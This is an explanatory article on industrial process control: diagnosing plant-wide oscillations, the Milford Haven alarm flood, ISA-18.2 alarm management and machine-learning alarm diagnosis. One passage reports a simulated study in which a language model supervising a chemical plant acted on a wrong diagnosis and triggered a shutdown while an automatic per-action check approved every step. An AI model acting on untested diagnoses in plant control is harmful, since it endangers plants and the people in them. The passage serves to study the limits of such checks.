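Most equipment weakens an oscillation as it passes through, so ranking measurements by power can help locate the source. Bauer warns that the ranking can mislead, because a signal carrying several disturbances will have a lower peak for each of them, however close it is to the source. In Bauer's case, the highest peaks were at the top of a reactor column, but the source was a badly tuned controller further upstream, which none of the nine measurements covered. The oscillation had entered the column with the feed.

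Thornhill and colleagues relied mainly on *nonlinearity* to trace the oscillation. A sticking valve produces a sawtooth or square wave, which contains *harmonics*, components at multiples of the main frequency that keep in step with it. Tanks and columns smooth the wave as it travels, so far from the valve it looks like a sine wave. In a square wave, the third harmonic is 33% as large as the main component. A large, slow tank weakens it three times as much as the main component, so the ratio falls to 11% after one tank and about 4% after two.

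To measure nonlinearity, an analyst makes artificial copies of a signal, called *surrogates*. The copies have the same spectrum as the original, but the analyst randomly shifts their frequency components in time relative to one another. If the original differs clearly from the surrogates, for example if its past predicts its future much better, the process that produced it is probably nonlinear. The signal with the strongest nonlinearity is the leading candidate for the source of the oscillation.

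This test is better than looking for the largest harmonics, because a working controller responding to a jagged disturbance can have larger harmonics in its output than the disturbance itself. Thornhill and Horch report that nonlinearity measures work very well in practice, but that nobody had a full theory of how the measures change as a disturbance travels.

In their refinery example, the test pointed to the steam flow loop in the group with the 6.9-minute period. The cause was a faulty sensor. Water collected in front of it until there was enough to siphon through, which made the reading swing each time. The other group's signals, from two pressure controllers, contained no nonlinearity. Thornhill and Horch suspected that the two loops were interacting, because changing one controller's setpoint made both pressures oscillate, but they did not confirm this.

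Interaction between healthy controllers is harder to find because nothing is broken. Thornhill and Horch describe it as an open problem, along with oscillations that come from a recycle. The most promising approach was *causality analysis*, which tries to find the direction in which a disturbance travels. One such method, *transfer entropy*, measures how much the past of one signal, x, improves the prediction of another signal's next value, y′, when the second signal's own past, y, is already known:

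T(x→y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. If T is larger from x to y than from y to x, the disturbance probably travels from x to y. Engineers at BP and University College London applied the method to a process with a recycle. None of the signals was nonlinear, but the causal map contained all the recycle's variables in the order of flow. This suggested that retuning any one loop would not help and that the plant needed a more advanced control scheme.

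Time delays, weakened signals, noise and other disturbances can all distort the result. If an unmeasured quantity drives two signals, the one that responds first can look like the cause of the other. In a regular oscillation with a two-hour period, a signal that lags another by 30 minutes looks the same as one that leads it by 90. If the oscillation is perfectly regular, each signal's past already predicts its next value, so the other signal can't improve the prediction. The method therefore depends on small irregularities that travel with the oscillation.

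### Confirming the cause

A cause identified by statistical analysis still needs a physical test. For a valve, the simplest check is to compare its position with its command, but *Optimal Transport Image Representation* notes that plants rarely measure the position. At Eastman, nobody measured the flow through the suspected valve either, but the plant's engineers knew of another measurement that could stand in for it, and this strengthened the evidence that the valve was the cause. They then tested just one valve in place, found the fault and repaired it. The oscillation stopped, which is much stronger evidence than any index because the engineers changed the suspected cause and the effect went away.

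One valve did not explain everything in the data. *Dynamic Canonical Correlation Analysis for the Extraction and Diagnosis of Plant-Wide Oscillations* (2017) points out that most studies of the Eastman data examined only the slow oscillation and missed or ignored faster ones.

Another common test is to change the suspect controller's gain. If its valve is sticking, the size and period of the oscillation should change. But where loops interact, changing the gain of any one can shift the period of the whole group, so a healthy controller can fail the test.

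Acting on an untested diagnosis can make a disturbance worse. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which the language model Sonnet-5 supervised the controls during a disturbance in feed composition. With low reasoning effort, the model diagnosed a sticking valve and changed vessel-level setpoints four times before it turned on the controls that correct composition. The resulting level swings triggered a safety shutdown after 11.6 hours. With high reasoning effort, it identified the composition fault and kept the plant running for the full 48 hours. An automatic check had approved every action in both runs. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that checking each action separately can fail to catch a wrong diagnosis.

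### How many loops perform poorly

The best-known large survey is Desborough and Miller's. They classified 26,000 PID controllers from many process industries, using data that Honeywell had collected over two years:

| Performance | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

"Open loop" means a controller was in manual mode or had its output stuck at a limit more than 30% of the time. This was normal for some controllers, such as those a plant uses only during startup. The fair and poor groups include sluggish loops as well as oscillating ones, so the survey doesn't give a figure for oscillation alone.

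Only about a third of the controllers performed acceptably. Desborough and Miller cite two 1993 studies, one by Bialkowski and one by Ender, that found the same proportion, and conclude that performance had not improved since then.

Nash, the president of a company that sells loop-monitoring software, is sceptical of the 1993 figures (Nash, 2020). Ender's figures came from projects at hundreds of plants, but engineers did not yet have the software to analyse large numbers of loops systematically. The accompanying figure for sticking valves, 11 out of 31, came from a single system. Nash's own data from 116 plants look much better. Only 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, 20% needed tuning, and 5% had stiction above 2%.

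Part of this improvement comes from the definitions, since Nash's 14% excludes controllers that are in their normal mode with their output stuck at a limit. The 116 plants were also customers of a monitoring company and probably took more care of their loops than most plants do. The data suggest that control has improved since the 1990s, but they don't allow a precise estimate of how much.

Estimates of the role of valves vary too. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) cites one source that attributes 30% of oscillation problems to valves, and Desborough and Miller's finding that valves are the main cause of 32% of inefficient controllers. But a sticking valve doesn't always limit performance. In the Durban refinery's test of seven problem loops, all seven valves exceeded a 1% limit for stiction and deadband, yet only three were limiting performance.

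Monitoring at this scale has to be automatic, since a typical control engineer in Desborough and Miller's survey looked after 200 to 400 controllers. Shah (2019) reports that the chemical company BASF monitors more than 30,000 loops at its Ludwigshafen site alone. *Peak performance* (Horch, Cox and Bonavita, 2007) describes how Eastman itself adopted a commercial version of the plant-wide methods at its site in Kingsport, Tennessee. However, according to *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* (Bauer, Horch and colleagues, 2016), it was still unclear which of the many published methods work well in industry.

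### When the controllers change

These methods analyse hours or days of past data and assume the plant behaved the same way throughout. Even conventional plants don't always meet that condition. In a student project, *Plant wide oscillation detection and diagnosis*, the software worked on data from a simulated steam system but remained unproven on real plant data. The project concluded that a data set with fewer setpoint changes was needed, whereas an always-on optimizing agent changes setpoints routinely.

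The period of an oscillation can change when an agent's learning alters its gain or when a data link slows. In the earlier two-agent calculation, the period at the stability limit is 6 steps when the data are one step old and 10 steps when they are two steps old. If the delay changed halfway through a recording, a single cause would produce two peaks in the spectrum and lower the regularity index. Similarly, if an agent began to use a different valve, a causal map would blend the disturbance's old and new paths.

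Those two agents would also pass the nonlinearity test. Their rules are linear, so their oscillation is smooth until it grows large enough to drive a valve to its limit. The test would then flag the valve, although the agents' combined gain causes the oscillation.

Newer methods can follow an oscillation whose period drifts. Chen, Wen and colleagues developed one in *Detection and time–frequency analysis of multiple plant-wide oscillations* (2023), but they still describe noise, changing conditions and several simultaneous oscillations as a challenge. Tracking a drifting period also doesn't reveal whether the equipment or an agent's strategy has changed, so engineers need a time-stamped record of every change an agent makes to its gains, setpoints and choice of valves.

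They could also freeze the agents' learning for at least five periods of the swing while leaving the current rules in control, so that every loop stays closed. This would restore the stable conditions that the older methods need.

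## The alarm flood at the Milford Haven refinery, 1994

The engineers who traced the Eastman oscillation worked from two days of recordings, but operators in a plant upset have to find the fault while it is still spreading. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, the operators had about five hours. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and they did not discover this before the plant exploded.

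The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and published its report in 1997. The case became the standard example of an *alarm flood*, commonly defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

### From a thunderstorm to an explosion

Lightning started a fire in the refinery's crude distillation unit on a Sunday morning. The storm also upset the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. Staff shut down other units during the morning but kept the cracking unit running.

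The trouble developed in three columns that separate the cracking unit's products. Liquid flows from the first, the deethaniser, to the debutaniser and then to the naphtha splitter. After the storm the level in the deethaniser fell, so its controller closed the outlet valve. This cut off the debutaniser's feed, so its level fell too and its controller closed its outlet valve. Both controllers were working correctly. When the flow returned, the deethaniser's valve reopened but the debutaniser's stayed shut.

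The debutaniser now filled with liquid that had no normal way out. Its pressure rose until relief valves opened and released material towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas. The material first passed through a knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it reaches the flame. The operators tried to lower the pressure by opening another route, back towards the unit's gas compressor. Liquid collected there too, and the compressor tripped. The gas it would have handled then also went to the flare, through the knock-out drum, which was already too full.

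The rush of gas carried liquid into the drum's corroded outlet pipe, which was not designed for liquid and broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud, which ignited at 13:23 with the force of at least four tonnes of high explosive. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and rebuilding cost around £48 million.

### An imbalance spread over separate screens

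An operator who saw the whole row of columns could have noticed that the debutaniser was filling while the naphtha splitter after it was emptying. This meant that liquid was not getting through the valve between them, whatever position the control system showed.

The displays showed each part of the process separately. A rising level on one screen could mean a column was recovering after a restart, and a falling level on another could mean a column was short of feed. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case summary, lists the lack of a process overview among the failings. The investigators recommended overview displays, with summaries of how much material enters and leaves each section where appropriate, and training in calculating this balance by hand.

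This check works without a correct reading of the valve. It needs only levels and flows, which come from other instruments.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.3 seconds. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the accident.

The control system had 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of them had high priority, so a high priority did little to set an alarm apart. The operators missed the alarm for high liquid level in the flare drum, the most direct warning of what was about to happen, when it came in among hundreds of other messages.

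An alarm flood can occur even when every alarm is working correctly. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues trace the problem to giving each measurement its own alarm, with limits chosen for normal operation. A single shut valve pushes levels, flows and pressures past their limits in one vessel after another, so most of the alarms result from the same fault. A measurement that swings back and forth across its limit adds a new alarm on every cycle.

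HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HSE also advised that the plant's ultimate safety should not depend on someone responding to a control-system alarm.

### How many alarms a person can handle

HSE also paid for a survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants, which Bransby and Jenkinson reported in *Alarming performance* (1998). Their earlier paper, *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997), described significant shortcomings at a number of the plants they visited. According to Human Factors 101, the full survey report concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable.

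The survey included 96 control-room operators at 15 sites. When they described their most typical alarms, they said that only 26% required them to take positive action. The average rate was five alarms in ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by Strobhar and Harvey. They also cite a study of 37 operator consoles by an industry consortium, which found an average of 2.3 in normal operation. Neither figure shows what an operator can manage. Strobhar and Harvey were involved in two experiments at Louisiana State University that tried to measure this, and Stanton and colleagues had run a simpler one:

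| Participants | Task | Alarms per ten minutes | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 students | Respond to alarms on a simulated pipeline for ten minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | Between 10 and 20 |
| 25 working operators | The same kind of task for an hour | 15, 20, 25, 30 | Between 25 and 30 |
| 45 volunteers | Pick out target messages from a scrolling list | 75, 150, 600 | Between 150 and 600 |

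The first experiment is reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010). Each student worked through all five alarm rates twice, once with the alarms listed in order of arrival and once with them grouped by category. Response times were the same at every rate up to ten. At 20 they were significantly longer, although grouping the alarms reduced the slowdown. The journal article of the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

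In the second experiment, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested pipeline and refinery operators with a more realistic mix of priorities. 5% of the alarms were high priority and 80% were low, whereas the students had received equal numbers of each. The operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 26 seconds for each falls behind by about seven alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that a queue began to form at that rate. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

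Buddaraju tested the highest rate only with the grouped display and the lowest only with the list, so the difference in displays may have affected the comparison. But grouping should have made the highest rate easier to handle, which suggests that the slowdown was real.

When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, they did about as well as the students at 10 alarms in 10 minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. A trial during calm operation would therefore not have shown the value of their experience.

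Alarms at Milford Haven came much faster than in either pipeline experiment. At 26 seconds per alarm, two people working without a break could have dealt with about 49 of the 275 alarms. They also couldn't have relied on postponing low-priority alarms, as the professionals did, because the plant had so few of them.

Reading an alarm takes less time than responding to it. Stanton and colleagues' volunteers only had to sort each message by clicking a button, while also comparing pairs of rotated figures. They did significantly worse with one message a second than with one every four or eight seconds, and their performance did not differ significantly between the two slower rates. If the two refinery operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had one every 4.7 seconds. They might just have managed to read them all, but only by doing almost nothing else.

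An operator running a plant will fall behind sooner than estimated here, because the pipeline experiments left out most of the operator's other work, such as phone calls, monitoring and adjusting the process. Chemical Processing therefore describes the second experiment as setting an upper limit.

### Fewer alarms do not always help

The evidence that removing most of the alarms would make operators perform better is surprisingly weak. Stanton and colleagues set the share of target messages at 2%, 6% or 10% and found that it made no significant difference to detection. With only five volunteers in each of nine groups, they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also cite a 1989 experiment by Sanquist and Fujita in which a system that removed 80% of alarms increased workload, and operators took longer to bring the situation under control.

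*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, describes a more realistic test. Six two-person crews of nuclear plant operators each worked through 16 simulated disturbances in a full control-room simulator in Norway. Depending on the setup, software removed none, about half or about three quarters of the alarms. The crews clearly preferred the largest reduction and didn't identify any important information that it had removed. Yet measures of plant condition, task performance, workload and awareness of the situation hardly changed. All the crews detected and handled the disturbances, whatever the alarm system.

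The researchers attribute this to the quality of the control room, where the alarm systems were generally well designed and crews who got less from the alarms could look for the information on other displays. Milford Haven's operators had no such displays. I expect reducing alarms to matter most in a control room where operators have little else to rely on, but no experiment here tested this directly.

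### Alarm fatigue

An alarm flood overwhelms operators for minutes or hours, whereas *alarm fatigue* builds up over months as operators who receive many useless alarms learn to dismiss them. Stanton and colleagues describe how each false alarm makes an operator more likely to assume the next one is false too.

Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, found both problems on modern ships. They questioned 65 officers on 15 ships and analysed machinery alarm logs from 11. The peak number of alarms in ten minutes ranged from 21 on a tanker to more than 2,000 on each of three cruise ships. One bridge officer said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." Among engine-room officers, 38% said that in a major upset they always had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them.

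The officers said that 29% of their most typical alarms required positive action, close to the 26% in HSE's survey almost three decades earlier. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's treatment plant produced 97,215 alarms in a year. On another, officers silenced many alarms without acknowledging them, which stopped those alarms from sounding again if the same quantity crossed its limit again. During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, bridge officers estimated hearing 50 to 70 alarms, but observers had counted 163.

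The researchers chose ships with good safety records, so an average ship may well be worse. But their figures for useful alarms depend on operators' opinions, which vary a lot. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, tested a related questionnaire first published in the HSE survey report. Qualified operators went through identical simulated upsets and rated every alarm on a five-step scale from "action" to "nuisance". Their agreement was 0.18 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. A plant that removes every alarm one operator calls useless will probably remove some that another operator acts on.

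Frequent alarms can also have a real cause. On the ship with the spa pool, two tanks in the steam system produced about 90,000 alarms in a year. The crew eventually found that someone had mounted two valves incorrectly, so their controllers were acting in the wrong direction. Widening the alarm limits would have reduced the number of alarms without fixing either control loop.

### Alarms among the other causes

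HSE identified several failings besides the alarms, which became the best-known part of the Milford Haven accident. Poor maintenance of plant and instruments contributed to the valve being shut when the system indicated that it was open. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The flare drum's pumps had originally removed liquid automatically at high capacity, but after the change operators had to switch to high-capacity pumping by hand, which gave them another task during an upset. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

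One accident can't show how much each of these mattered. We can't know what would have happened with 50 alarms instead of 275, and operators who had seen the flare drum alarm might still have misunderstood it or acted too late. The count also covers only the last eleven minutes, when the debutaniser had already been overfilling for much of the morning. The accident does show that trained people who are actively trying to control a plant can fail to notice a critical warning.

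Other accidents make it less likely that Milford Haven was a freak event. Two people died in explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, in 1998. According to HPOG, an industry group on human performance in oil and gas, operators there had routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 in one incident. But such cases can't show how often alarm floods lead to disaster, because investigators look for alarm problems after accidents and rarely investigate plants that cope with a flood.

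HSE's finding about the failure to shut down may be its most useful, because operators can shut down a plant without diagnosing the fault. HSE recommended clear guidance on when to begin a controlled or emergency shutdown. With such guidance, the operators could have stopped the feed to the columns without first finding the shut valve.

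## The ISA-18.2 standard for alarm systems

In 1999, two years after HSE's report on the Milford Haven explosion, EEMUA, a UK association of equipment users, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. The guide contained the first widely circulated targets for how many alarms an operator should receive. The International Society of Automation (ISA) built on it in ISA-18.2, an American national standard first issued in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted that standard into IEC 62682 in 2014.

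The two standards have developed together since then. According to ISA, its committee based *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the second edition of ISA-18.2, on the international text. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682, then adopted some of the 2016 changes, such as covering equipment that comes with its own control system. EEMUA released a fourth edition of its guide in 2024. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition uses the same terms as the standards and adds material on remote sites.

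InTech's *Groundbreaking ISA18 Committee Looks to the Future* (2022) reported that ISA's committee planned to start on the standard's next version in 2023. *OperAItor* (2026), a test of AI agents on a simulated chemical process, still followed the 2016 edition in November 2026.

IEC words its requirements with "shall" and its recommendations with "should". Plants that follow the standards have to review their alarms and measure how the alarm system performs, but the numerical targets are only recommendations. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British regulator HSE, lists the 2015 British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a paper from Siemens, which sells control systems, describes ISA-18.2 as the minimum that US regulators and insurers expect.

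### What counts as an alarm

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) gives the 2016 definition of an alarm: an audible or visible signal that notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that requires no action from the operator is not an alarm, even if the information is useful. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has separate categories for such messages, including alerts, events and prompts.

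This definition excludes much of what control rooms display. A modern control system can attach six or more alarms to a single measurement, such as high, very high, low, very low, bad signal and fast change. Siemens describes projects that switch on all of them and leave the limits at 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% of the measuring range. A plant with 1,000 measurements could start up with 6,000 alarms that nobody chose. In many control rooms, more than half of the alarms that stay on indicate only that a motor is not running.

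Applying the definition can also add alarms, because a condition that needs a response should have an alarm. Siemens argues that the Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people and injured 180, might not have happened if key level alarms had warned the operators. A plant that only tries to lower its alarm count could remove alarms that its operators need.

### From philosophy to audit

ISA-18.2 divides alarm management into ten stages. The first is the *alarm philosophy*, a document in which a company sets its rules for priorities, displays, responsibilities and acceptable workload. During *identification*, engineers collect possible alarms from hazard studies, operating procedures and incident reports. During *rationalization*, they test each candidate against the standard's definition of an alarm and record the reasons for keeping it. In *detailed design*, they choose the deadbands,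 delays and displays, and *implementation* covers testing the alarms and training the operators.

The next stages are *operation*, in which operators respond to alarms using written procedures, and *maintenance*, in which technicians take alarms out of service for repairs and keep a list so that they remember to restore them. *Monitoring and assessment* means measuring the system's performance and comparing it with the targets. *Management of change* requires someone to review and authorize each change to an alarm before anyone makes it. An *audit* checks whether these work practices are effective, and its findings feed back into the philosophy.

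A new plant starts by writing its alarm philosophy, while an existing plant can start by measuring how its alarms perform now. The work continues for as long as the plant runs, because sensors age and the process changes. Siemens recommends keeping the results of rationalization in a master database and regularly comparing them with the settings in the running system. A comparison might show that someone changed a limit from 10.0 to 99.99, which could silence the alarm without deleting it. The database also helps engineers who are afraid to delete an old alarm because they assume someone had a reason for it.

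Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of staff time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) advises plants that meet most of the targets to begin with the few alarms that sound most often. If alarm priorities are badly out of balance, it recommends a full review, because changing them one alarm at a time can make the balance worse.

### Rationalizing one alarm

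Take a made-up buffer tank that a pump empties. If the pump stops, the level can rise by 1% of the tank's height each minute. At 95%, a safety system cuts off the feed and shuts the unit down. The control system came with default alarms at 80% and 90%, and the level sometimes reaches 82% in normal operation. The review team records these answers:

| Question | High-level alarm on the tank |
|---|---|
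| Cause | The pump has stopped or the outlet is blocked |
| Consequence if nobody acts | The unit shuts down |
| Response | Start the standby pump; if the level still rises, cut the feed |
| Time the response takes | 10 minutes |
| Limit | 84% |
| Priority | Medium |

The limit follows from the other answers. The level can rise by 10% in ten minutes, so the operator has to hear the alarm before the level passes 85%. The alarm also has a one-minute delay to filter out brief peaks, which lowers the limit to 84%. The default alarm at 90% would leave too little time, and the one at 80% would sound when nothing was wrong, so the team deletes both.

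The IChemE Safety Centre expects that an operator will typically need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement start to recover.

The team also looks for duplicate alarms. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* gives the example of a pump that stops and sets off separate alarms for the failure, low flow and low pressure. Here the team keeps the pump alarm because it comes first, and the level alarm because it also detects a blocked outlet. The operator learns nothing new from the flow and pressure alarms once the pump has stopped.

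An alarm's priority depends on how severe the consequence is and how much time the operator has to respond. VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee who works for the control-systems company Emerson, advises teams to consider only the direct consequence. Almost every alarm would get a high priority if teams also considered what could happen if the operator and the safety system both failed, such as a tank overflowing and catching fire.

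*Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a simple use of alarm severity at a US physics laboratory, where critical alarms notify experts at any hour and other alarms are held until business hours.

### The targets

IChemE Safety Centre lists these targets from the standards:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate per operator console | About 1 alarm in ten minutes |
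| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Time in flood | Less than 1% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Less than 1%, or 5% at most |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | None |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

Under the standards, the maximum manageable rate over long periods is an average of two alarms in ten minutes. An alarm flood ends only when the rate falls below five alarms in ten minutes. A *chattering* alarm switches on and off repeatedly, and VanCamp reports that engineers usually apply the term to an alarm that activates at least three times in a minute. A *fleeting* alarm comes and goes quickly without repeating. A *stale* alarm stays on for a long time, usually more than 24 hours.

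The targets assume a large plant with a central control room. Ten alarms can account for 5% of the total only if at least 200 different alarms have sounded. The simulated process in *OperAItor* has 22 alarms, so its top ten always account for at least 45%. The IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to adjust the targets.

### Deadbands, delays and suppression

An alarm without a deadband sounds again each time a noisy measurement crosses its limit. With a deadband, a high alarm comes on at the limit L and clears only when the measurement falls below L − h, where h is the width of the deadband. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm may become stale, staying on after the problem has gone.

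An *on-delay* makes the alarm wait until the measurement has been past its limit for a set time. This prevents alarms from short peaks, but it uses up some of the operator's response time and can hide a short event that matters. An *off-delay* keeps the alarm on until the measurement has been normal for a set time. This merges repeated alarms into one, but a second fault during the delay does not sound a new alarm.

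Siemens gives these starting values from the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2, to be adjusted for each plant:

| | Flow | Level | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadband, as a share of the measuring range | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Delay in seconds | 15 | 60 | 15 | 60 |

*Shelving* lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back automatically. The system has to provide a list of all shelved alarms. The condition behind an alarm can get worse while the alarm is hidden. Shelving can also make the performance figures look better than they are. VanCamp points out that hiding a stale alarm lowers the count without fixing anything.

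*State-based suppression* automatically hides alarms that are irrelevant to the plant's current state. Siemens describes a distillation column that can set off hundreds of alarms when it fails. The control system identifies the column's state and uses a table prepared by engineers to determine which alarms to show. If a faulty signal leads it to pick the wrong state, it may hide the alarms that would have revealed the fault. At Milford Haven, for example, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and suppression logic that relied on that signal would have been wrong too.

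### Sixty alarms from one oscillation

Suppose an oscillation with a two-minute period reaches twelve measurements. Each swings 2% of its range above and below its average and has a high alarm set 1% above that average. Each alarm therefore sounds once per cycle, or five times in ten minutes. Together they produce 60 alarms in that time, six times the flood threshold. Under the usual definition none of them is chattering, because each sounds only once every two minutes.

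At the lowest point of the swing, each measurement is 3% below its limit, so a deadband wider than 3% keeps the alarm on through the whole cycle and it sounds only once. The seven flow and level alarms have 5% deadbands and sound once each. The deadbands for the five pressure and temperature alarms are too narrow, so these sound five times each, which makes 32 alarms in the first ten minutes.

Each measurement is above its limit for 40 seconds, a third of the cycle. An on-delay of 60 seconds silences the level and temperature alarms. The flow alarms still sound once each, and the pressure alarms sound every cycle.

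| Alarm settings | First ten minutes | Each later ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No deadbands or delays | 60 | 60 |
| Suggested deadbands | 32 | 25 |
| Suggested deadbands and on-delays | 19 | 15 |
| 4% deadband on all twelve, no delays | 12 | 0 |
| One group alarm for all twelve | 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 |

How often the group alarm sounds depends on when the measurements peak. If all twelve peak together, the group alarm clears after each peak and sounds five times in ten minutes. If their peaks are spread evenly over the cycle, at least one measurement is always above its limit, so the group alarm sounds once and never clears.

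These settings affect only what reaches the operator, so they don't change the oscillation or its causes, such as controller gains, delays or a sticking valve. Unlike a thermostat's deadband, an alarm deadband doesn't affect what the controller does.

Fewer alarms can make it harder to notice that the oscillation is getting worse. With the 4% deadbands, the swing could grow by almost half without setting off a new alarm. A group alarm that never clears would not sound again, however large the swing became.

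Grouping still helps, because an operator who gets one message has time to look for the cause. A better message would report the oscillation itself, using something like the regularity index from the Eastman case. That index needs about five cycles, or ten minutes here. The new alarm would also have to pass rationalization, so the plant would need to choose a response in advance, such as undoing the latest tuning change.

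### Results in plants

Many plants miss the targets by a wide margin. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, but Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes thousands a day as common in the chemical industry. ISA mentions reports of averages above 1,000 an hour. In a student thesis, Hills compared one company's alarm data with the standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the limit, which is 25% to 30% if the limit is 5%.

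These figures show that some plants are very far from the targets years after the first guide, but none comes from a representative survey, so they don't show how many plants comply. Missing alarm management still contributes to deaths. According to exida, a safety consultancy, five workers died in a gas-well blowout in Oklahoma in 2018. The US Chemical Safety Board named the lack of an alarm philosophy, rationalization and state-based alarming among the contributing factors.

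Much of the excess in alarms is often easy to remove. VanCamp reports that in many control systems about ten sources produce 80% of all alarms. Siemens describes control rooms with an average of ten alarms in ten minutes. If ten sources produced 80% of the alarms in such a room, fixing them would reduce the rate to two in ten minutes, the most that is manageable under the standards.

The best before-and-after figure comes from a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group. According to Siemens, the study found that on- and off-delays, combined with other changes to alarm settings, cut the alarm load by 45% to 90%. If operators started with ten alarms in ten minutes, they would still get between 1 and 5.5, so only the largest cut would meet the target. The study measured how many alarms reached operators, not whether operators handled disturbances better. In the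 nuclear simulator experiment described earlier, fewer alarms made almost no difference to performance.

A plant can estimate the effect of new alarm settings before adopting them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking a past month or year of alarms and counting how many would have sounded under the new settings. This takes little work and poses no risk to the plant. However, it can't show how operators would have acted with fewer alarms, so it predicts workload much better than safety.

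### Objections to the targets

The targets have a weak scientific basis. VanCamp writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees, and that validating them needs more research on human performance. The pipeline experiments in the previous section give some support to the flood threshold but much less to the average of one alarm in ten minutes, which depends on how long real faults take to correct. VanCamp recommends treating the published figures as a starting point and asking the plant's own operators.

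Averages can also hide floods. In VanCamp's example, a plant averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above its target of 12 but below its limit of 18 for taking action. A timeline of the alarms showed long periods of unacceptable performance. A plant that averages one alarm every ten minutes receives 4,320 alarms in 30 days. Adding the 275 alarms from the last minutes at Milford Haven would raise that average only from 1.00 to 1.06 alarms per ten minutes.

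The standards address this with separate measures for floods, but the target for time in flood has the same weakness. One percent of 30 days is just over seven hours, so a plant could have a five-hour flood and still meet the monthly target. The highest count in any ten minutes is the only target in the table that would reliably reveal such a flood, so it is the best choice for a manager who looks at a single number.

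*Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* (Dorgo, Tandari et al., 2021) reviews the available measures of alarm system performance and finds that they focus on the number of alarms instead of their quality. A plant can meet every target in the table with alarms that come too late or recommend the wrong response. Rationalization is supposed to prevent this, but its quality depends on the people who do it.

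Fixed alarm limits can also cause false alarms when a plant starts up or changes its product, because engineers chose the limits for normal production. State-based alarming is the standard solution, and it works well when the states are few and clearly defined. An always-on optimizing agent can move a plant to operating points that none of the defined states cover. Alarm limits that follow the agent's setpoints would avoid false alarms, but no alarm would sound if the agent moved the setpoints into a dangerous range.

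Limits based on consequences are more robust. The tank's 84% limit is calculated from the shutdown level and the operator's response time, so it remains valid when an agent changes the level setpoint. But the calculation is based on the level rising by at most 1% a minute. If the agent increased the feed so that the level could rise by 1.5% a minute, the operator would have just over six minutes to respond instead of ten. The review should therefore record the highest feed rate used in the calculation, and management of change should prevent the agent from exceeding that rate until someone has recalculated the limit.

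### Machine learning and language models

A common use of machine learning is to recognize an alarm flood that resembles an earlier one. *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* describes a method that compares a flood's alarm pattern with those of past floods whose causes engineers know. The method also estimates whether the flood is of a new type, which matters because a confident match to the wrong cause could mislead an operator. On data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, it performed better overall than two simple baselines and four earlier methods. Floods are harder to classify in real plants, because alarm settings and equipment change over time.

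Language models can read alarm messages without training on a particular plant, but a 2026 test found that a very simple rule did better at finding the cause. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, simulated alarm storms on real telephone and data network layouts, so they knew the true source of every alarm. They scored each method by how often its first choice was correct:

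| Method | Correct first choice |
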